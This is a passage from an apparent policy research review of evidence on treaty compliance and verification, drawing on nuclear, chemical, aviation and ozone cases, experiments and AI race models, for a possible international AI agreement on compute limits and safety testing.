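| Allowing for measured differences (Simmons) | Up to 27 points |
| Allowing for hidden influences (von Stein) | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Matching similar countries (Simmons and Hopkins) | 24 points in the year after acceptance |

The matching estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's 13. Simmons and Hopkins concede that matching assumes there are no hidden influences, so it cannot fully answer her objection. Both sides find some effect in the early period, but they disagree about how large it was and how long it lasted.

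Even if Article VIII mainly selected states that were already willing to comply, that kind of selection could still be useful. If an AI treaty admitted only states with a working test institute and a testing law, members would know whom they could trust with sensitive results. But this knowledge could become outdated after a change of government. Von Stein concludes that a state's legal promise under Article VIII does little to restrain it once the conditions that led it to sign have changed.

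Selection might also explain another result in the review by Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman's *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, reports that studies found much smaller effects when states ratified a treaty than when they signed it, and no effect when it entered into force. Hoffman infers that treaties work through persuasion and social pressure. However, researchers would also see a change around the time of signing if governments sign after changing their policies. To distinguish these explanations for an AI treaty, researchers would need records of each state's testing and training runs from years before it signed.

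### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Selection is an even bigger problem in studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reports in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that in 50 years only North Korea withdrew, and no country managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

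But a government that wanted nuclear weapons had good reason to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or leave it. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. The members' compliance record would therefore look good even if the treaty had not changed any government's plans.

In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu gave two reasons why the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might restrain its members. It gives states information about one another's behaviour and capabilities, which makes cheating riskier, and it can affect politics within each country. The statistical evidence is mixed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies, which reached different results, and examines whether the treaty's effect can be identified at all.

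The treaty's effect is hard to estimate partly because so few states remain outside it. If only four do, and one of them changes a policy, the share of outsiders with that policy shifts by 25 percentage points. Researchers can instead compare countries before and after they joined, but a country may join because it has just given up its nuclear ambitions. A compute cap would provide even less data, because only a few countries can train frontier models.

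### Oversight in arms control agreements

Two recent studies of how states have designed arms control agreements used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. Both came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so their results are preliminary.

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has the right to check what states declare. At the next level, states only report on themselves, and below that, they can raise concerns but have no binding procedure. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

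Some agreements, such as the naval treaties between the world wars, need no oversight. Others may lack it because they require little of their members. The 40% figure therefore does not mean that states could break two in five agreements unnoticed.

States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that strong verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The categories used in the count are loose, since the examples of independent inspection include SALT and the INF Treaty, which the two superpowers verified themselves. The count also excludes inspections that continue under older agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention.

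*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) examines whether states verify agreements more strictly when the weapons are more dangerous. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, how much inspectors can see and whether a state can delay or refuse an inspection. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons.

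There were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36. START I, an earlier nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow, scored highest, at 59. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of such treaties to political symmetry, meaning both sides had the same reason to demand strict checks and could insist on them. They find that treaties among many states have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

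For AI, this suggests that a model's danger alone will not persuade states to accept intrusive inspections. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties for frontier models to be easier to achieve than deep access to systems or training data. The scores depend partly on the weight they gave each feature, which readers can change in their online tool.

Neither study measures whether states complied. Strict verification did not always keep states in an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 49, among the highest, but the United States withdrew from it.

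Adding a count of known breaches to the database would not solve the problem, because better inspectors find more breaches. Suppose states break one treaty 10 times and inspectors find 8 of the breaches, while states break another treaty 20 times and outsiders find only 1. The official record would show eight times as many breaches of the first treaty, although states broke the second twice as often.

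## Laboratory experiments, simulations and war games

Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem that troubles treaty statistics, although the players are usually students risking a few euros.

### A catastrophe at a known threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether fear of a shared disaster is enough to make people cooperate. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool and could buy ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. The instructions did not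 mention climate change, so the results apply equally to other shared dangers.

Without the threshold, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a €0.10 chip returns only €0.05 to its buyer although it brings the group €0.50. A known threshold of 150 chips makes it a coordination problem, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others will. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, they reach 135. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and return €0.75, a net cost of €5.25, but without them that player loses €15, so contributing is in that player's own interest. If the others contribute nothing, one player cannot reach 150 alone and does best to contribute nothing too.

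The experiment had four versions, with ten groups in each.

| What the players did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| The loss (between €10 and €20) | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| The threshold (between 100 and 200) | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| The loss and the threshold | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, because even the smallest possible loss was larger than the cost of a fair share. Cooperation collapsed, though, when the threshold was uncertain. Once the pool holds between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so nobody has a selfish reason to pay €1 for the chip. But the group as a whole gains €2 from each extra chip and would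 do best to buy all 200.

Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the threshold. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged. When it was unknown, players pledged slightly more on average (15.8 chips) but contributed about half that (7.7), and 82% fell short of their pledges. They said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

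Two of the groups that knew the threshold failed. In each, one player contributed far less than promised, and everyone in the group lost €15 as a result.

### How much uncertainty is too much

By the same reasoning, cooperation should collapse when the threshold could lie anywhere in a range wider than about 15.8 chips. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds the €1 price only if R is below that figure. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges and 100 students in each.

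| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that they probably come from the same groups, so they are not an independent replication. The three middle rows are new and fit the theory well.

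Nobody knows the level of capability or compute at which an AI model becomes catastrophically dangerous. A treaty could set an exact limit, such as 10^25 FLOP, but states would not have the same reason to obey it as the players in the experiment, who stayed above 150 chips because falling short brought certain disaster. A state that trained a model at twice the agreed limit would probably suffer no disaster, and would know this in advance, so the treaty would need its own penalties.

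The formula also implies that players can tolerate a wider range of possible thresholds when the loss is larger. If the loss were at least €95 instead of €15, each player would have a selfish reason to contribute, provided that the others did, even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments that believed an AI catastrophe would destroy them might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. Governments that doubted there was any such point would not, and the experiments do not cover this kind of doubt, because every player knew that the threshold existed.

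Better science might, over time, narrow the range in which a threshold could lie. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of narrowing it with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six. Each player received $40 and could put up to $4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

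Groups that knew the threshold had an average 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 did not help (38%). One that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference could easily be due to luck. The narrower warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. Even so, only two of those ten groups gave the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, or $22 per player. Tests that locate dangerous AI capabilities only a little more precisely may therefore change little, and states may still take risks even when the tests are precise.

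### Linking a public good to trade

If fear is not enough, states can penalize countries that refuse to contribute in another field, such as by imposing tariffs on them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied this with 600 students in groups of five. In each round, a player handed in a red card to supply a public good or a black card to free-ride. In the unlinked game, everyone kept the gains from free trade whichever card they played. In the linked game, players who handed in red cards imposed tariffs on those who handed in black cards, who retaliated.

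Linking turned the dilemma into a coordination problem. When the gains from trade were high, a player did better by playing a red card once three of the other four had played red. When the gains were low, a player did better with red only once all four others had played it.

Groups played the unlinked game for five rounds and then voted four times on whether to link, with five more rounds after each vote. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote to link moved the whole group into the linked game, and every player could still play either card. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes out of five if the gains from trade were high and four if they were low. If the vote passed, the players who had voted to link had to play red in all five of the following rounds.

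| Gains from trade and voting rule | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Red cards in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| High, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Low, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Low, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Groups that chose to link may have been more cooperative to begin with, so comparing them with unlinked groups has the same selection problem. Comparing the two voting rules avoids this problem if every group is included. With low gains from trade, players across all groups ended with about 81% red cards under the multilateral rule and 59% under the unilateral rule. With high gains, overall earnings were similar under the two rules because multilateral groups took longer to start linking. Failed attempts to link did lasting damage under the unilateral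 rule. In 15 of 18 cases, the group kept failing or gave up on linking.

A third version required a majority vote but still let those who had voted for linking play black. It did no better than the unilateral rule. In the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

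This favours an AI agreement with a minimum-participation clause over one country imposing tariffs and hoping that others follow. But the laboratory computer enforced the commitment by making those players hand in red cards, whereas a government that had joined an AI agreement could still cheat. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to get states to join than about how to make them comply. It also assumed free trade in the unlinked game, which is optimistic in 2026.

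### Paying to punish

Standard theory predicts that selfish players will not punish a free-rider if punishing costs them money and brings them nothing. The best-known test of this prediction is *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), in which 112 students in Zurich played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or invest them in a project. An invested token returned 0.4 to each of the four players, so the group received 1.6 in total while the investor lost 0.6.

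In ten of the rounds, players could see how much each of the others had invested and pay to reduce any other player's earnings. A 10% reduction cost 1 token, 50% cost 9 and 100% cost 30. In the main version, the computer reshuffled the groups after every round, so players could not expect to benefit later from punishing someone.

Players punished anyway, and they punished others more heavily the less those players contributed relative to the rest of the group. Contributions in these reshuffled groups averaged 58% of the tokens, two to four times as much as in the rounds without punishment, where contributions fell almost to zero.

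These results count against the claim that states will never carry out a threat that harms them too, such as the threat to end their own restraint in the earlier example of ten states, because some of the Zurich students would have carried it out. But the students knew exactly who had contributed what, while an AI inspectorate would often have to work from ambiguous evidence. The students also had equal power to punish, and states do not. Anger may also influence a student deciding alone more than a cabinet that has to consider its country's exporters.

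### Simulated AI races

Han and colleagues have applied evolutionary game theory to AI. In their simulations, a population of developers follows fixed strategies, and higher-earning strategies spread as other developers copy them. In the original model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), pairs of developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe developers take precautions in every round, which makes them slower than unsafe developers, who take none but may cause a disaster or be found out.

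A simplified version shows the main result. Suppose the prize is worth 1, unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, and p is the chance that an unsafe developer has a disaster and loses its winnings. Payoffs are averages per unit of time, so working s times as fast multiplies them by s.

| | Against a safe developer | Against an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer gets** | 1/2 | 0 |
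| **Unsafe developer gets** | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

In this model, unsafe developers are s times as fast as safe ones, but cutting corners leads to disaster with probability p. Everyone is better off if all are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But when the two strategies are equally common, safety earns more only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they cut corners even though all would be better off if nobody did. Below 33%, they also cut corners, but in the model this is beneficial innovation. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review of this work, concludes that only the middle region needs regulation.

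Penalties for unsafe developers help in that middle region. With a 50% chance of disaster, moving all developers from unsafe to safe practices raises the average payoff from 0.375 to 0.5. With a 20% chance, the same change lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5, which the modellers call over-regulation. A regulator who did not know the risk could not tell which case applied.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes punishing only developers who break a promise to be safe. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour when the risk is intermediate, without suppressing innovation when the risk is low. However, a state that plans to cheat can refuse to make the promise, just as it can refuse to sign a treaty, so joining must offer it some benefit,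 such as the other side's restraint.

Whether regulation counts as over-regulation depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes AI risk as falling more on individual developers or users than on everyone. That is why unsafe development with a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable in its model. If the disaster were global, nobody would call preventing such development over-regulation. The simulations suit competition between companies over ordinary products much better than a race between two states towards superintelligence, where neither would have time to copy a more successful strategy.

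### War games and surveys

War games use people, who can argue, bluff and invent new options, instead of fixed strategies. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies while facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements and had difficulty making them hold.

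War games are useful for finding ways an agreement might fail that its drafters had not considered. They cannot show how often agreements would fail, because the facilitators' beliefs about AI shape what happens and no control group plays without the feature being studied. To reliably detect whether inspections raise the survival rate of agreements from 50% to 70%, a researcher would need about 90 games with inspections and 90 without.

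Surveys can reach far more people, including officials and voters whose support a treaty would need. But stated support for an AI agreement resembles the pledges in the threshold games, which poorly predicted how players acted when they could gain by free-riding. A more informative survey would randomly vary the terms it described, for example by telling only half the respondents that foreign inspectors would enter their country's data centres. It could then measure how much support fell when people knew what the treaty required.

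## Case histories: arms limits, safety inspection and data sharing

Governments have had to decide whether to let inspectors into nuclear plants, close chemical factories or hand over virus samples. Their decisions are the nearest evidence of how states would treat an AI agreement under pressure. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five security arrangements with AI in mind. All five appear below, along with cases from aviation, ozone protection, influenza research and data protection.

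### Nuclear safeguards in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check these declarations using measurements, seals and cameras. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to notice within about a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing. The IAEA cannot punish a state for a violation; its board of 35 states can only report the violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

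Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found the accounts in order. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them in the same complex they were visiting. The inspectors had a legal right to request a special inspection elsewhere, but had no information to justify one. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring and make a single bomb from it within months. War interrupted the plan, and the victors then forced Iraq to open its sites.

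North Korea's case went differently because inspectors caught the discrepancy in its declaration. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA chemists analysed samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite images showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. When the IAEA asked to visit them in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

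The United States then negotiated, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. It had been caught early enough for a response, but the strongest response available was a war that could have destroyed much of Seoul.

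The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997 to close the gap that Iraq had exploited. A state that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a government that is hiding nuclear work can decline it. Iran applied it for a few years, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

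An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for relief. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, according to the IAEA, and then abandoned them step by step.

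Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating is less risky for a government without rival parties or a free press, and that American leaders believe their country is powerful enough to leave without severe consequences. Inspectors can help detect cheating, but they cannot stop a powerful state from openly withdrawing. On this record, an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing is at least as likely to end through withdrawal as through cheating.

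### The INF Treaty

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, with each side's inspectors watching the other. Inspections ended in 2001 under the treaty's terms, and each country then relied on its own intelligence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that armies kept these missiles close to many other weapons, and that officials on both sides worried about what long-term inspectors might see.

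In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. The treaty allowed some long-range tests from fixed launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. By the American account, Russia disguised its tests by firing the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and then over short distances from a mobile one, so that each test looked legal on its own. Russia denied the charge and made its own accusations about American launchers in Romania.

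The two governments argued for more than four years before the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later, it test-launched a missile that the treaty would have banned, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington.

Inspections might well have missed this missile even if they had continued, because the permanent American inspectors had been stationed at a ballistic missile factory in Votkinsk and a different company developed the cruise missile. Perkovich's explanation is that Russia may have come to regard the treaty as a bad bargain once the military balance changed. A compute limit could face that problem much sooner, because the balance in AI can change within months.

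### The end of New START

New START, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, so that neither could keep a large reserve ready to quickly exceed the limits on deployed weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the treaty's checks. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover as long as inspectors could still count them. The two sides also exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, gave every missile its own identifying number, and told each other when missiles moved. For example, Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the Votkinsk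 factory.

The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them, and the United States declared it in breach in January 2023. The following month, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then stopped sending its data too. Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits.

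Russia and the United States mostly seem to have kept to New START's limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. The officials relied on satellites and other intelligence, which gave them less certainty than inspections would have. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the U.S. State Department declined to certify Russian compliance and complained that the lack of notifications from Russia had removed a main source of information.

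Three years of restraint without inspectors is encouraging, but neither side had much to gain from a breach. Both had planned their new weapons assuming the limits would hold, and each already had enough warheads to destroy the other. By contrast, a state that held back from training a powerful model would be giving up something it did not yet have.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification, and Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals if they fully loaded every missile and bomber, which it considers highly unlikely. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to load its submarines and several years to refill its empty missile silos.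 How long a rival has to respond to a nuclear buildup therefore depends on which weapons a state expands first.

The breach has also hurt the prospects for a successor treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, some members of Congress want talks on a new treaty, while others point to Russia's record of breaking the old ones. Trump wants the next treaty to include China. He met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the meeting produced only a pledge of further dialogue and no agreement on weapons, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. China has more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it wants the other two to make deep cuts before it accepts limits. A country that is behind in AI could object to a compute limit for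 the same reason.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. It took effect in 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

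Any member can also request a challenge inspection of another, at 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. No state used this power in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused state would retaliate with a request of its own.

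Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but it kept some back and continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW investigators documented attacks, and a joint UN and OPCW team worked to identify those responsible until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of its mandate in 2017. The OPCW's members then gave the organisation the power to assign blame itself, and suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021.

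The convention left Syria with far fewer chemical weapons, and its investigators made denial much less plausible, but the attacks continued. Syria began to cooperate with the OPCW only after eleven years of membership, when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and new authorities took over.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Members can consult one another, complain to the Security Council and submit annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. Wasil and colleagues reported in 2024 that the convention's permanent support unit had three full-time staff.

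The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of this work, employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use on intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. The West learned the scale of the programme only from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

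The Biological Weapons Convention required some members to give up very little. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed, so its compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained it. The Soviet Union had much more to give up, and it continued its weapons program after signing.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Its ambassador argued that a violator could still hide large programmes in undeclared buildings. Wasil and colleagues also mention American concern about companies' trade secrets, and the drug industry would not have accepted inspections that exposed them.

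### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Vaynman and Volpe argue that such dilemmas depend on two properties of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Inspectors need closer access when the two are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors might learn more unrelated secrets when a technology is widely used. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so having both does not by itself prevent arms control.

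They classified 24 military technologies, some of them twice because the technology changed over time. This gave 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. States agreed limits with few obstacles. | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft. States often agreed limits, with no inspections or tightly restricted ones. |
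| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States agreed some limits, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970. Almost no limits emerged. |

Military nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from civilian, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually separate from other industries. A foreign inspector at an enrichment plant therefore learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or communications, which helps explain why so many governments accept IAEA inspections.

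Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as satellites became more capable. In the 1960s American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Satellites had also become essential to navigation, communications and intelligence, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much.

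Vaynman and Volpe use long-range rockets to test their theory against Coe and Vaynman's explanation, which attributes the 1970s missile treaties to better satellites. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but it could not tell the military and civilian programmes apart because their rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the military missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had become larger and different from them. This change in the rockets explains why Washington dropped its demand for inspections, though better satellites surely helped too.

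The theory fits the Biological Weapons Convention less well. Biotechnology has many uses and its military applications are hard to recognise, so the theory predicts that no treaty would exist. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support because it is so weak, which is reasonable but makes their prediction hard to disprove. They also judged each technology's properties themselves, already knowing the outcomes.

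They expect military AI to fall into the same category as drones and cyber weapons, because it would be hard to recognise without access to the system's inner workings and would spread through the whole economy. This applies only indirectly to a compute limit, because their data exclude components such as microprocessors and a limit on the largest training runs would cover a few enormous facilities rather than every military use of AI. But those facilities serve many purposes at once, so the transparency-security trade-off would remain.

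Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should restrict harmful behaviour when they cannot restrict a technology. States could, for instance, ban certain cyberattacks without limiting the models that might carry them out. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. A late response may be acceptable for a cyberattack on a bank, but it would be useless against a model that nobody could control.

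### Aviation safety audits

AI safety testing has a closer precedent in civil aviation than in arms control. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crews as long as these meet minimum international standards. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has regularly audited whether governments have the laws, inspectors and procedures to apply those standards. It publishes the results and warns other states of serious problems.

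The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments of foreign aviation regulators since 1992. If a country's regulator fails, that country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell tickets on those flights under their own codes.

Thailand failed both ICAO and FAA safety reviews in 2015. ICAO warned that Thai officials were not properly checking airlines before licensing them. Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA lowered Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its international airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

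The FAA's penalty against Thailand worked partly because it fell on airlines, which then had reason to press their own government for reform. Thailand also had no wish to refuse what the FAA required, since no government benefits strategically from poor aircraft inspections. A government might, however, benefit from skipping a safety test to release an AI model before a rival. Such a penalty has little effect on a country whose airlines do not fly to America.

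The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in mutual recognition. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees, and regulators abroad had largely relied on the FAA's approval. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA followed two days later, after most other countries had acted. European regulators conducted their own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

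The FAA was among the most experienced regulators in the world, so an audit of its laws and staffing would have given little warning of problems. An AI agreement that accredited national test institutes could have the same weakness. Other members could guard against this by occasionally repeating an institute's tests, though they would lose some of the savings from mutual recognition.

### The Montreal Protocol

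The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out ozone-depleting chemicals such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol limits production, but the way its members handled countries that could not or would not comply also offers lessons for testing agreements.

The Montreal Protocol combined several incentives. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them, so staying out meant losing both suppliers and customers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. Richer members have contributed more than $4 billion to a fund that has paid for new equipment and training in those countries since 1991.

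When a member of the Montreal Protocol falls behind, a committee of ten states examines the reasons and recommends a response. The members can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members offered Russia money to close its CFC factories, on condition that it reported its progress, and restricted its CFC exports despite its objections. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late. Managerial and enforcement theorists can both cite this case as evidence, since the members used aid and trade restrictions together.

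A later breach was harder to detect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although members were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using CFC-11 illegally to make insulating foam. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The treaty's reporting system had missed the breach for years because the offenders were private firms that reported nothing.

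The protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so members did not have to give up refrigeration. Wealthy countries also expected their own citizens to benefit greatly from a drop in skin cancer. A secret CFC factory could not give a country a decisive military lead, so members could tolerate a six-year delay in discovering a breach.

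### Influenza samples and the Pandemic Agreement

Since 1952, laboratories around the world have sent influenza viruses to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which uses them to track the disease and choose vaccine strains. For decades the network operated with little agreement on what countries would get in return for their samples, and companies used the samples to make vaccines that many of those countries could not afford.

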